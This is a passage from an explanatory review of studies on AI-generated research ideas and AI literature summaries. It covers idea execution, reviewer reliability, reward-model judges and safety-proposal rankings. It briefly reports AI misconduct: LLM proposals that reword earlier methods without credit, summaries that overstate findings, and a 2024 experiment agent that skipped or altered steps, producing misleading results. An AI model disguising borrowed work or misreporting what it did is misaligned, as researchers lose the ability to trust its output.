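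The favoured explanation is that reviewers consider more once they can see a finished project. Reviewers of the proposals often wrote that an idea would be exciting *if* it worked, while reviewers of the papers could see whether it had. One AI idea for making models more empathetic, for example, did no better than a basic prompt asking for empathy. Reviewers of the papers also noticed missing comparisons and high computing costs, which reviewers of the proposals had mostly overlooked.

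This explains why scores might fall in general, but not why the AI ideas fell so much more. Perhaps LLMs tend to propose more than researchers can carry out. Their proposals often included large human studies that nobody had time to run, and one relied on a dataset that doesn't exist.

The first scores also poorly predicted how a particular idea would turn out. The correlation between an idea's overall scores before and after execution was −0.09 for AI ideas and 0.16 for human ones. With so few projects, the true correlation could be moderate in either direction.

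The ban on changing the method kept the comparison fair, but it is unlike ordinary research. Li and Chen (2026) point out in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* that the idea in a published paper is rarely the one the project started with, because researchers revise it as results come in. A scientist who starts from an AI idea could fix or drop the weak parts after a week. Si and colleagues measured the ideas as written, so the study may understate what a good researcher could make of both the AI and the human ideas.

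### How a borrowed idea can look new

Some of the AI ideas may not have been new at all. Unlike the Stanford reviewers, the 13 experts in Gupta and Pruthi's (2025) *All That Glitters is Not Novel* were told to assume that an LLM had copied each document and to look for the source. Of the 50 documents, 36 were new proposals generated with Si and colleagues' published code on topics the experts knew well. The other 14 were examples that developers had chosen to publish, four from the Stanford study and ten from The AI Scientist, a system that writes whole machine-learning papers.

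The experts scored each document from 1 (completely original) to 5 (a one-to-one match with the method in one or two earlier papers). A 4 meant that much of the method came from two or three papers without credit. Gupta and Pruthi emailed the source papers' authors to check every score of 4 or 5, and lowered the score where those authors disagreed. They confirmed 12 of the 50 documents (24 per cent) as plagiarised, or 36 per cent if cases where they couldn't reach the source authors are included. The published examples did no better than the new proposals, as they confirmed plagiarism in five of the 14 examples and seven of the 36 proposals.

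One of those published examples, *Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification*, proposed a way to estimate how confident an LLM is in its answers. A 2023 paper had already described the same method, and its authors confirmed the match. The 2023 paper uses a "weighted adjacency matrix", in effect a table of how similar each of the model's answers is to each of the others, which the AI proposal called a "resonance graph". In the Stanford study, the AI proposal had received an average overall score of 6, while the human idea paired with it got 5.5.

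Raters can't spot a copied idea if they haven't read the source. Even those who have can easily miss it, because readers often recognise a method by its vocabulary and an LLM can restate it in new terms. Someone who read the 2023 paper may not connect it with a resonance graph, and searching for that term won't find the paper. The Stanford reviewers could search online, and in 80 reviews they linked to earlier work to show that an idea wasn't novel. But they were scoring several qualities in half an hour and had no reason to suspect copying.

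Automatic checks have a similar weakness. Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o write disguised copies of 480 papers, then tested whether various tools could catch them.

| Method | Copies caught |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given the source paper | 88.8% |
| GPT-4o, given the source paper | 89.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, searching Semantic Scholar | 51.3% |
| GPT-4o, searching Semantic Scholar | 68.5% |
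| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from memory | 1.3% |
| GPT-4o, from memory | 32.7% |
| OpenScholar, an AI literature-search tool (36 copies) | 0% |
| Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker (36 copies) | 0% |

The models could usually spot a copy when they were given the original, so the difficulty was mostly in finding the original. Real cases are probably harder to catch, because each disguised copy in the test came from a single paper. The test included no original proposals, so it can't show how often the tools would wrongly flag one as copied. The models and search tools date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may find sources more easily.

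The 24 per cent figure comes from a sample of 50, so its margin of error runs from roughly 14 to 37 per cent. The experts knew what they were looking for, which may have made them too quick to report it. Checking with the source authors helps, although people can also be quick to see their own work in someone else's. The larger problem is that Gupta and Pruthi never ran the same search on human proposals. Stanford reviewers also found many human ideas derivative, so nobody knows how much of the 24 per cent is specific to AI.

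Undetected copying could account for the AI ideas' whole lead in novelty in the 2024 study. If 24 per cent of them deserved a 2 for novelty instead of the average 5.64, the AI average would drop to about 4.77, just below the human 4.84. This is only a rough illustration, because reviewers looking for copying would lower some of the human scores too.

### Plans for somebody else's idea

Even if an AI's ideas may be borrowed, it might still be good at planning a project that a scientist has thought of. Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues (2026), in *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II*, tested this with eight real projects, on subjects from gravitational waves to laser fabrication. For each project, an expert supplied a title, background and goal, and a graduate student or postdoc who worked on the subject wrote a one-page plan without AI.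 Mid-2025 versions of ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek each wrote a plan from the same information, making 32 proposals in total.

Four senior physicists, all co-authors of the study, rated the proposals blind on four aspects of planning. The human plans averaged 3.52 out of five and the AI plans 3.51, with the human plan scoring higher in five of the eight projects. The study reports that the AI's advantage was larger when the human plan was weaker, with a correlation of −0.95, but much of that correlation arises because the advantage is calculated by subtracting the human score.

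The human reviewers correctly identified 79 per cent of the AI proposals and 72 per cent of the human ones, although individual reviewers ranged from 59 to 88 per cent. (The abstract gives 100 per cent for human reviewers, but only the AI reviewers did that well.) Reviewers suspected AI when a proposal looked "too clean", had no citations or set out round-number timelines, and they took jargon such as "donuts" and "blobs" as a sign of a human author. The review was therefore only partly blind, and a reviewer who dislikes AI writing could have marked it down without meaning to. The two AI reviewers, Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, identified every proposal correctly and scored the AI plans about a point higher than the human ones.

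People supplied all eight ideas, so the study did not test whether AI can think of a good question. Its 32 one-page plans are also too few to rule out a modest difference either way, and the four human reviewers often disagreed.

### Were the comparisons fair to both sides?

The human writers in the 2024 study may not have offered their best work. Thirty-seven of the 49 came up with their idea on the spot, and on average they placed it in the top 43 per cent of ideas they had worked on, which is close to the middle. But the AI system wrote thousands of ideas and submitted only the ones it ranked highest. A scientist's best idea of the year might have easily beaten the AI's ideas.

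*AInstein* (2025) set a tougher standard by comparing LLM solutions to research problems with the solutions in papers submitted to a 2026 conference. Twenty AI researchers rated both without knowing which were which. Like earlier judges, they rated the LLM's solutions more novel, and they found no significant difference in feasibility (p = 0.69). Time pressure can't explain this result, because the human solutions came from finished papers. But these researchers were also judging text, so the result could have the same flaw as the first Stanford one.

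*IdeaTaste* (2026) compared proposals from six LLMs, four of them released in 2026, with human papers from the same year. Human reviewers scored the AI proposals lower on most measures, which is evidence that the problem persists in newer models. The comparison isn't clean, though, because the reviewers labelled the AI proposals as AI-generated much more often than the human papers, and the human papers described ideas that had already survived months of testing.

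It is hard to tell from the text alone whether an idea has been tested. Li and Chen took 26 pairs of ideas, each with one version that researchers had carried out and one untested rewrite. A judge who read only the text preferred the rewrite in ten pairs, and letting the judge search the literature did not prevent this. An idea that has survived experiments may well read as more modest than an untested one.

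None of these newer comparisons involved carrying out the AI's ideas, so they can't show whether the drop in ratings after execution would be smaller today, or whether it happens outside AI research. Both Stanford studies used prompting projects, where a failed idea wastes about a hundred hours. The physics study covers another field but not the choice of ideas. In a field where a project takes three years and requires a telescope, an AI idea that looks better than it is would do far more damage, but researchers might also examine it much more carefully before starting.

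### Choosing experiments and choosing questions

The strongest evidence that models have improved since 2024 concerns a related skill. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) sets eight open-ended AI research tasks, such as selecting training data and making models resist adversarial prompts. The model being tested decides what experiment to run and interprets the result, while a separate coding agent, the same in every run, writes the code. Each run can use up to 40 hours on a single H100, an Nvidia AI chip. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same rules, without AI help in designing experiments, and at least two attempted each task.

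Jaffe and Sherburn compared the models with the best human attempt at each task. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 used computing time 2.3 times as efficiently (95 per cent interval 1.15 to 4.37), so on average it would need about 17 hours on the chip to reach a score that took the best expert 40. Its runs cost $282 each, while the experts' runs cost $9,123 on average, including their pay.

This is a strong result about choosing experiments, but proposing a research question requires different judgements. In TasteVal, someone else has already chosen the problem, and the model gets a score after each attempt, usually within ten minutes, so a bad guess wastes little time and is soon corrected. Someone choosing a research question has to guess whether the answer will matter, whether anyone has already found it, and whether the available methods can find it. They may wait years to learn whether they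 guessed well.

In one of the benchmark's side experiments, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the score from an earlier model, Opus 5.0, on four tasks, so it had to work out its own measure of progress. Its efficiency fell from 1.12 times the expert level to 0.54. The drop suggests how much the score helps, but with only four tasks it could be chance, and the experts had worked with the score. Even so, a research question offers much less guidance than those four tasks did.

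The benchmark also gives no credit for novelty, whereas a reviewer of research ideas would mark down a well-known recipe even if it worked. Jaffe and Sherburn had an LLM classify 540 of the models' submissions by originality, and none contained a component that was missing from the literature. The strongest runs mostly combined existing techniques, and *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) found a similar leaning towards synthesis in the ideas LLMs propose. The human experts didn't invent anything on these tasks either. Of their submissions, 72 per cent combined known parts and another 20 per cent followed an existing recipe. The tasks may not have needed invention, in which case they can't show whether a model is capable of it.

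AI agents that run experiments more reliably could still reduce the time researchers lose on weak ideas. The 2025 Stanford study took about 4,400 hours of researchers' time. When Si and colleagues tried to automate the same work in 2024, their agent often skipped or altered steps, which made its results misleading. In TasteVal, Claude Opus 4.8 did about as well when it ran its own experiments as when it directed the coding agent. Researchers whose experiments run on a computer could now have an agent try ten ideas before they commit to one, but a biologist whose experiment takes a year still has to choose mainly by reading the proposals.

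## How reliably can scientists or AI judge AI-generated ideas?

A scientist who chooses among AI suggestions by reading them must be able to tell the weak ones from the strong ones. One test is to show people the same idea twice and see whether they score it the same way. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, did this with 63 researchers from six departments at Duke University. A third were faculty, and the rest were postdocs, graduate students and research staff.

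The researchers rated seven ideas in each of two rounds, a median of 23 days apart. An LLM system wrote six of the ideas from summaries of each researcher's own publications. The seventh, the control idea, came from a recent paper by someone else in their field and appeared in both rounds without warning. Researchers scored each idea on eight qualities, such as originality and clarity, then gave it an overall score from 0 to 10. The two rounds produced 7,938 ratings.

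### Rating the same idea twice

Test-retest reliability measures how far ratings repeat when the same people judge the same thing again. It is the share of the variation in scores that stays put:

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\text{variation that repeats}}{\text{variation that repeats} + \text{variation that does not}}$$

Zhang and colleagues found a reliability of 0.59 for overall quality (95 per cent interval 0.35 to 0.76), where 1 means that everyone gave the same score both times and 0 means that the first score does not help predict the second. They summarise the reliability as a range from 0.59 to 0.74. The higher figures probably come from analyses that leave out people whose scores changed by unusually large amounts.

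At a reliability of 0.59, the typical error in a single rating is about 1.6 points out of ten. Because both ratings contain error, a score has to change by about 4.4 points (1.96 × √2 × 1.585) before we can be confident that the person has changed their mind. If a researcher rates an idea 7 this month and 4 next month, the 3-point drop could easily be noise. At a reliability of 0.74, with the same spread of scores, the threshold would still be about 3.5 points.

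The same error makes it hard to pick the better of two ideas. If a researcher would, over many readings, score one idea a point higher than another on average, a rough calculation suggests that they would rank the two correctly after a single reading of each only about two times in three. With a two-point gap, it would be about four times in five. Averaging many people's scores removes most of this noise, so the group comparisons in other studies can still be informative, but a scientist choosing a project alone doesn't have other people's scores to average.

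The reliability figure may even overstate how well the raters judge ideas. Each researcher had a different control idea, so someone who scored everything generously would look consistent without being any good at telling ideas apart.

Researchers rated some qualities more consistently than others. Agreement between the two rounds, on a similar scale from 0 to 1, was 0.60 for originality and 0.52 for feasibility, but only 0.28 for clarity (interval 0.02 to 0.54). Yet clarity and applicability best predicted the overall score, so researchers seem to have given a lot of weight to a quality they rated less consistently.

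The evidence for noise is stronger than the evidence for the drift in the paper's title. The control idea's average score rose by 0.44 points between rounds, but chance could explain that (p = 0.12). The weight researchers gave to each quality didn't change significantly either. Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the time of day, the days between rounds, the quality of the ideas shown just before, or being a faculty member predicted the control's score, and none did.

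### Fitting an AI system to the first round

Zhang and colleagues also tried to adapt their system to the researchers' preferences. The system had written 100 ideas for each person, and an LLM evaluator chose the six to show. After the first round, the team adjusted the evaluator's scores to match the human ratings and had it choose six again from the same 100. On ideas not used in the adjustment, the adjusted evaluator's prediction error was 1.86, compared with 15.35 for a version that weighted all eight qualities equally.

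The new selection scored 0.29 points higher than the old one, but the score of the unchanged control idea also rose, by 0.44 points. After Zhang and colleagues subtracted each person's change on the control, the new selection scored 0.16 points lower than the old one (interval −0.77 to 0.45, p = 0.61). Among ideas that appeared in only one round, the same adjustment reduced the gain from 0.57 points to 0.12.

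Fitting a system to scientists' ratings could still help, because the interval includes a gain of nearly half a point. The correction relies on one repeated control idea per person, which is a noisy measurement, though it was enough to cast doubt on the apparent gain. On average, 2.78 of the six ideas were the same in both rounds, so the new selection had limited room to improve. A cleaner test would have given some researchers a second round of ideas chosen by the unadjusted evaluator.

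The control ideas scored substantially higher than the AI ideas in both rounds. The control ideas were a demanding comparison because they came from published papers that other researchers had cited.

### Thousands of authors and their own puzzles

Sixty-three people at one university are a small sample. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) turned to scientists who had recently written a paper about a problem and so should know it best. They collected 121,640 preprints posted after 2023, 68 per cent of them in biology, 20 per cent in medicine, 9 per cent in social science and 3 per cent in chemistry. An LLM, o3-mini, extracted each paper's puzzle, background and hypotheses. The researchers then gave 26 other models only the puzzle and the background, and each model wrote as many hypotheses as the paper had.

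The design fails if the authors' answer was in the models' training data. Bao and colleagues therefore left out arXiv, whose papers are a standard part of LLM training data. They also searched a sample of a public training set for 8,000 paragraphs from the other preprint sites and found four matches, all false alarms. Only the companies that make closed models can run this check on those models, so some contamination is still possible.

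The puzzle itself might also give the answer away. To prevent this, Bao and colleagues used software to compare the meaning of each sentence in the puzzle and background with the authors' hypotheses, and discarded the material if any sentence was too similar. Their threshold caught 95 per cent of deliberate paraphrases. Two people then checked 300 of the surviving puzzles. One judged that 92 per cent revealed nothing about the direction of the authors' hypothesis, and the other said 82 per cent. Most hints came from puzzles worded as goals, such as how to enhance something.

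Each author received five AI-generated hypotheses about their own puzzle, chosen to be as different as possible. They rated each hypothesis's novelty, feasibility and probability of being true, and how willing they were to pursue it. Of 6,749 participants, 5,259 passed the checks for careless answers and gave 25,139 usable sets of ratings.

That is about one participant for every 18 papers. Those who replied resembled those who didn't in age, publications, citations and earlier work with AI, but people with strong feelings about AI may have been more likely to reply.

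All the raters knew that an AI had written the hypotheses. Bao and colleagues can therefore compare the AI hypotheses with one another, but they can't separate the quality of an idea from people's reaction to its source. The survey also didn't collect ratings of human hypotheses, so it can't show whether the AI's ideas were better or worse than a colleague's.

### Which ideas did scientists want to pursue?

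The table shows how much willingness to pursue a hypothesis changed with each factor when the others stayed the same. The first four rows compare hypotheses rated by the same person.

| Difference | Change in willingness (points) |
|---|---|
| One point higher for probability of being true | +0.31 |
| One point higher for feasibility | +0.13 |
| One point higher for novelty | +0.12 |
| 0.2 closer to the scientist's own hypotheses, on a similarity scale with a maximum of 1 | +0.26 |
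| Rater is the most cited in the field instead of the least cited | −0.16 |

Perceived probability counted more than twice as much as novelty. In the 2024 Stanford study, by contrast, reviewers' overall scores for a proposal correlated closely with novelty and hardly at all with feasibility. The studies differ in field and method, but also in stakes, because the Stanford reviewers were scoring proposals they would never have to carry out, while these authors were considering their own work for the next few years.

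Bao and colleagues interpret the result as risk aversion. That is part of the explanation, but even a scientist who doesn't mind risk has a reason not to spend a year testing a hypothesis that they think is probably false.

Scientists also preferred hypotheses that resembled their own. They rated these as less novel but more feasible and more likely to be true, and were keener to pursue them even after allowing for those ratings. This preference may be sensible, since someone who has already worked on an idea has the equipment and knows the methods. *IdeaTaste* offers some support for this view. When experts reviewed its AI proposals blind, the ones whose ideas matched no human paper did worst, which suggests that they were weak directions and not overlooked opportunities. But expert reviewers may also favor familiar ideas, so this evidence isn't fully independent.

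A researcher who asks an LLM for new directions and picks the suggestions that feel most plausible may therefore end up with ideas close to the ones they already had.

Senior scientists were less willing than junior scientists to pursue the AI's hypotheses, although both groups rated them about equally novel, feasible and probable. This reluctance was small, though Bao and colleagues call it a blanket one. The gap between the most and least cited scientists was equivalent to about half a point of perceived probability. It was also mostly limited to social science, where it was 0.51 points, compared with estimates of about 0.06 in biology, 0.07 in chemistry and 0.12 in medicine.

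The researchers may have been reluctant because the hypotheses came from AI, or because they came from outside the team. A professor with a full lab and many unfinished projects has less use for an outsider's hypothesis than a new postdoc does. Including a few hypotheses from people outside the team would have distinguished between these explanations. The survey also measured only what people said they would do, and nobody has checked which hypotheses they went on to test.

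Social scientists gave the AI's hypotheses the lowest ratings for novelty, feasibility and probability, though the differences between fields were small. Bao and colleagues tentatively suggest that models do worse in fields where scholars disagree about basic interpretations. Social scientists may also simply rate more strictly than other scientists.

### The missing null hypotheses

A hypothesis usually predicts that something has an effect, while a null hypothesis predicts that it doesn't, for example that a popular supplement has no effect on memory. Many papers include a null hypothesis only as a formality for a statistical test. Bao and colleagues counted only null hypotheses where the researchers expected to find no effect.

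Human authors propose a null in about 0.8 per cent of papers, but all 26 models proposed one much less often, as did AI research agents that can search the web. The models were somewhat more likely to propose a null when the human authors had, but in 90.6 per cent of those cases no model did. The gap remained when the models were given more of the paper's introduction and when they were tested on journal articles published in 2026.

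Models most likely propose few null results because of their training text. Journals publish positive findings far more readily than negative ones, and researchers often leave failed experiments unpublished, so the text contains few claims that something doesn't work. Later training may also contribute, because companies tune models to give answers people like, which can make them too agreeable. But untuned models didn't consistently propose more null results, which counts against that explanation.

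Humans might also do better because their hypotheses come from finished papers, and many authors had preliminary results or already knew how the study came out. Someone who has seen an experiment fail can easily hypothesise that there is no effect. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that no input could give a model this knowledge, so part of the gap may come from laboratory experience and not from a difference in how people and models reason.

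Even so, a researcher who relies on an LLM for a list of directions will almost never see a null hypothesis unless they ask for one. This is a practical risk because a null hypothesis can save other laboratories from chasing an effect that isn't there.

Hypotheses from ordinary chat models tended to be similar to one another, while those from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were about as varied as the human authors'.

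Bao and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in published work. They used software to identify abstracts with no null statement among 38.9 million papers in medicine and social science from 2010 to 2025. On average, 74 per cent of abstracts in medicine and 77 per cent in social science had none. This share had been falling for years, plausibly because of reforms such as registering a study's predictions in advance. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the share rose in both fields, and more sharply in medicine, where researchers use more AI.

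This correlation is weak evidence that AI is responsible. Bao and colleagues didn't know which of the papers' authors had used an LLM. A null statement in an abstract may report a result rather than a prediction, and their human checkers couldn't reliably tell the two apart. Scientists may also have moved towards large datasets, where small effects more often reach statistical significance.

Timing also makes it hard to attribute the rise to AI suggestions. A medical study usually takes a year or more to go from idea to publication, so most papers published in early 2023 began before ChatGPT existed. AI could have affected how those papers were written, but not what they set out to test. Bao and colleagues had an LLM polish 100,000 older abstracts and found that the share of null statements didn't change, so polishing alone doesn't explain the rise either. If AI suggestions are responsible,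 the effect should keep growing as studies conceived after 2022 are published.

### AI judges of AI ideas

If scientists' ratings are this noisy, an LLM judge might be an attractive replacement. Bao and colleagues gave the same instructions to the authors and three LLMs, then compared their scores. The LLMs were Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek's R1, and OpenAI's o4-mini Deep Research, which searches the web.

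No judge's ratings correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' on novelty, feasibility or probability, so a judge's score accounts for at most 12 per cent of the variation in the scientists' scores. Part of the shortfall comes from the scientists' own inconsistency. If their ratings were as noisy as the ones at Duke, even a judge that perfectly predicted each scientist's settled opinion would reach a correlation of only about 0.77, the square root of 0.59. A real judge also can't tell which scientists mark generously, which lowers the achievable maximum further, but 0.35 is still well short of it.

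The AI judges' main problem was that they scored almost everything slightly above the middle of the nine-point scale and rarely gave weak ideas the low marks that experts did. Telling them to use the extremes of the scale barely helped, widening the spread of their scores by 0.33 points. Describing the scientist's own ideas to the judge, so that it could imitate that person, raised agreement in most settings but made the web-searching judge worse at rating novelty.

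The judges also rated AI hypotheses as more novel than the authors' own. DeepSeek R1 gave the AI hypotheses 7.30 and the authors' 6.20, while Gemini 2.5 Flash gave them 6.67 and 4.36. GPT-4.1 similarly gave higher scores to AI-assisted student proposals.

The survey can't show whether this is a bias towards machine writing, because no expert rated both sets of hypotheses. Human experts in the Stanford study also rated AI ideas as more novel when judging them on paper. Another explanation may be that the background in each paper leads up to the paper's hypothesis, so any reader who has just seen the background will find that hypothesis less surprising. Whatever the cause, a developer who uses an LLM to compare the novelty of AI and human ideas should expect the AI ideas to score higher, whether or not they are more novel.

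### A model trained on scientists' preferences

Bao and colleagues then used the ratings to train a judge of their own. They started from Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and turned each scientist's ratings into pairs in which the scientist had scored one hypothesis higher than the other. The model learned to give every hypothesis a score, $s$, under a standard rule for pairwise choices:

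$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

Two hypotheses with equal scores each have a predicted 50 per cent chance of being chosen, and a hypothesis that scores one point higher than the other has a 73 per cent chance. Training adjusts the scores so that these predictions fit the scientists' choices as closely as possible, and it also separates the scores of hypotheses that the scientist had rated far apart. This kind of judge is called a reward model.

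The table shows how often each method picked the hypothesis that a scientist had rated higher. These ratings came from scientists whose answers were not used in training.

| Method | Novelty | Feasibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, scoring each idea separately | 30% | 36% | 43% |
| o4-mini Deep Research, scoring each idea separately | 43% | 41% | 55% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, an existing reward model | 49% | 53% | 55% |
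| o4-mini Deep Research, comparing the two ideas directly | 61% | 59% | 61% |
| New reward model, range across four fields | 62–63% | 57–66% | 64–68% |
| New reward model trained only on biology, tested on biology | 69% | 62% | 67% |

Random guessing would score 50 per cent. The judges that scored each idea separately often did worse, probably because they gave both ideas the same score and a tie counted as a wrong answer.

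Bao and colleagues report that their model beat the strongest existing judges by up to 27 per cent, or 14 percentage points on average, but those judges score each idea separately. Its lead over an LLM that compares the two ideas directly is a few points, and for feasibility in biology the general model did slightly worse. However, the LLM's choice shifted when the researchers rephrased the question.

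They also write that the model's accuracy exceeds the agreement rate between human reviewers. The human figure of 61 per cent comes from 26,731 conference submissions and measures how often two sets of reviewers agreed on which of two papers was better. The two papers in a pair had different reviewers, so one harsh reviewer could flip the order. The reward model had the easier job of predicting one author's choices between ideas about one puzzle. A fair comparison would ask a second expert in the same field to predict that author's choices.

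The training also showed that more novel ideas tended to be less feasible. A version trained only on novelty did worse than chance at picking the more feasible idea in all four fields.

A tool that is right about two times in three could help someone cut a list of 200 suggestions to 50, but it would be a poor way to choose the final one. It was also trained on what preprint authors liked in one survey, and Zhang and colleagues' second round gives reason not to treat one set of ratings as permanent. Bao and colleagues say that such a model will need recalibrating as fields change.

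### Choosing between safety proposals

The models used as judges in that study are now old, but stronger ones have also struggled with a similar task. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models prefer the same proposals as experienced researchers in AI safety, the field that tries to prevent AI systems from causing harm. All three authors did this work at Anthropic or through its fellowship programme.

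Claude Opus 4.6 wrote several proposals for each research question. Four researchers scored each set of three from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then revised their scores. Before the discussions, their preferences agreed only 53 per cent of the time, barely above chance. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, while others arose because, for example, one person had misread the proposal.

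Agreement rose to 68 per cent when Baig and colleagues kept only the preferences that people held strongly after discussion. It rose to an estimated 77 per cent when they then kept only the 92 pairs with scores at least two points apart. For this estimate, they drew each proposal's score at random from the two researchers outside the discussion that had set the benchmark's answer. Agreement was 83 per cent for the 50 pairs in which a single outside researcher had scored both proposals.

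The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' choice in 60 per cent of pairs. This is barely distinguishable from guessing, because with only 92 pairs each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, and the highest of several scores would usually be above 50 per cent even if every model were guessing. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, both among the strongest models at general tasks, scored near chance.

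Fable 5 did better, at 69 per cent, on 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions. Baig and colleagues think that future models could catch up with human researchers. They also found some evidence that models judging two answers to the same question give too much weight to how well each one fits the question, which doesn't show whether the proposal is worth six months of work.

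The test in *TASTE* may understate what models can do. One reader on the forum LessWrong argued that neither the models nor the people had enough resources to form a considered opinion, and asked about web search. In the main test, a model read two proposals and gave the probability that each was better, while the human scores came from people who had discussed the proposals with a colleague. The comparison would be fairer if several models debated the proposals before answering.

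Models do better at research judgement when they can measure results. In Jaffe and Sherburn's tests, which returned a score after each attempt, Claude Opus 5.5 chose experiments more efficiently than the best human experts. On TASTE, by contrast, a model has to judge a plan without any results.

Developers can train a model against a measurable score millions of times, but they have far fewer expert verdicts on proposals, and those verdicts are noisy and may be wrong. When researchers carried out the Stanford ideas, the experts' earlier scores barely predicted the scores given afterward. TASTE's only answer key is the researchers' preferences, so carrying out both proposals in even 20 of its pairs would help show whether the experts agree because they can tell which plan will work or because they were trained to like the same things.

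## Does AI help researchers understand a literature?

Researchers need to know what others have published to judge whether an idea is new, and many scientists now learn part of this from AI summaries. The claim that AI helps them understand a literature can mean that the AI writes good summaries, that researchers feel well informed, or that they can answer questions about the field after closing the tool. Any of these can be true without the others. For example, a student can hand in an excellent AI summary without learning anything from it, and a professor can feel up to date after reading one that omits the most important paper. Experiments have often measured the quality of summaries, less often how well informed people feel, and hardly ever what they know.

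### How good are the summaries?

OpenScholar, a system that writes answers from a collection of 45 million scientific papers, has done well with experts. Times Higher Education's *New chatbot ‘outperforms PhDs on literature reviews’* (2026) describes the tests, which appeared in *Nature*. Experts in computer science, physics, neuroscience and biomedicine compared its answers with ones by PhD students. They preferred OpenScholar's answer 51 per cent of the time when it ran on a small open model and 70 per cent of the time when it ran on GPT-4o. ChatGPT without the paper collection won only 31 per cent of the time. (The article calls the stronger version ScholarQABench, which is really the name of the test questions.)

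A 51 per cent preference is close to an even split. The 70 per cent preference may be partly due to length, because the two versions' answers averaged 706 and 1,447 words and the human answers averaged 424. The experts liked the breadth and depth of the AI answers, which is an advantage for someone who wants an overview, but the PhD students who wrote the human answers might have covered more if they had also written 1,400 words. Experts also can't mark an answer down for omitting a paper they have forgotten or never read.

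*Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) tested AI tools on a literature the team already knew in full, so they could count the articles the tools missed. Schultz had led a published review of the "Spanish plume", a weather pattern linked to severe storms in western Europe, and had found 102 articles that use the phrase. In July and August 2026, the team asked five AI tools to find them.

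| Tool | Model | Articles found | With a university library login |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | GPT-5.6 Sol | 42 | 82 |
| ChatGPT Deep Research | GPT-5.6 Sol | 40 | Not tested |
| Gemini Deep Research | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16 | Not tested |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 5 | 15 | 79 |
| Claude web interface | Claude Opus 5 | 7 | Not tested |

Only 18 of the 102 articles discuss the plume at any length, and each tool found between 4 and 12 of those. The library login helped a lot, partly because it also got the software past websites that block automated visitors. The American Meteorological Society makes its articles free after a year, but its website blocked Claude Code, which found none of the society's 11 articles before the login. A scientist who gets a list of 15 papers can't easily tell whether the field is small or the software couldn't access other papers.

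Al Kalbani and colleagues then had Codex, Claude Code and NotebookLM each record how all 102 articles used the term. NotebookLM is a Google tool that answers from uploaded documents, and it ran on Gemini 3.5. Nearly all the quotations the tools copied were accurate, and all three recognised the 18 articles that discuss the plume at length. But Codex also classified 66 of the 84 passing mentions as long discussions, NotebookLM 65 and Claude Code 34. Someone relying on Codex would think that 84 articles discuss the Spanish plume in depth, rather than 18. The human classification depends on where Schultz's team drew the line, but a slightly different line wouldn't explain a difference that large.

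Each tool also wrote a synthesis of the articles. Schultz and an outside expert on severe storms scored the three texts blind, from 1 to 5, and both gave every text higher marks for accuracy than for insight. The outside expert gave 3.6 to 3.8 for accuracy and 2.3 to 2.5 for insight. Schultz preferred Claude Code's text by a wide margin, while the other expert rated all three about the same, so the scores can't rank the tools. The prompt probably lowered the insight scores somewhat, since it banned unsupported statements and never asked for interpretation. Nobody scored a human synthesis on the same scale, so it's hard to say how bad the insight scores are. Specialists made a similar complaint in *Peer-reviewed by human experts*, a critique of an AI-written review on how training one limb strengthens the other. They said the review restated known mechanisms without connecting them to the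 number or quality of the studies.

Some errors would have misled a newcomer. NotebookLM's text claimed "absolute consensus" on one point, although the prompt had forbidden using the word without evidence. The text also described the plume as warm, moist air, whereas in the original 1968 definition it is warm, *dry* air lying above a moist layer. The tool had faithfully repeated a mistake found in several of the articles, and only a reader who knew the definition would notice.

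AI summaries of single papers also often overstate the findings. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, checked 4,900 summaries by ten LLMs for conclusions broader than the original texts supported. In a hypothetical case, a trial finds that a drug reduced pain in 80 older women over six weeks, and the summary says that the drug reduces pain. Most of the models overgeneralised even when the prompt asked for accuracy. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B did so in 26 to 73 per cent of cases.

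LLM summaries were also more likely than human ones to contain broad generalisations, with an odds ratio of 4.85 (95 per cent interval 3.06 to 7.70). Peters and Chin-Yee describe this as nearly five times more likely, but the ratio compares odds, not probabilities. If 10 per cent of the human summaries overgeneralised, about 35 per cent of the LLM summaries did, or three and a half times as many. If 30 per cent of the human ones did, the LLM figure would be about 68 per cent, a little over twice as many. The gap is large either way. The models tested date from 2024 and early 2025, but the "absolute consensus" came from a 2026 tool, so the problem hasn't gone away.

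The choice of papers can shape a literature review as much as the writing does. *Writing literature reviews with AI* (Lahlou, Gouttebroze and colleagues, 2026) describes an LLM reviewing research on food systems from a pool of 280 papers. When the LLM chose the papers, its review was mainstream and politically neutral. When the researchers chose them, the same LLM with the same prompt wrote a critical review concerned with power. Nobody had asked for either slant. The two selections overlapped by only 20 per cent. Two human teams might also have chosen differently, but a person who asks for a single AI review won't see how a different selection would have changed it.

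### LitPivot: feeling better informed

*LitPivot* presents software that ties reading to the researcher's own idea. Its developers had first planned a tool for checking AI-generated audio for made-up content, but found that almost nobody else worked on the problem. They switched to text, found that area crowded, and narrowed the plan again. LitPivot supports this back-and-forth, in which reading changes the idea and the new idea changes which papers matter:

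1. The researcher writes down an idea. An AI search engine finds related papers, and the software adds work that those papers cite.
2. The software splits the idea into a problem, a contribution and an evaluation.
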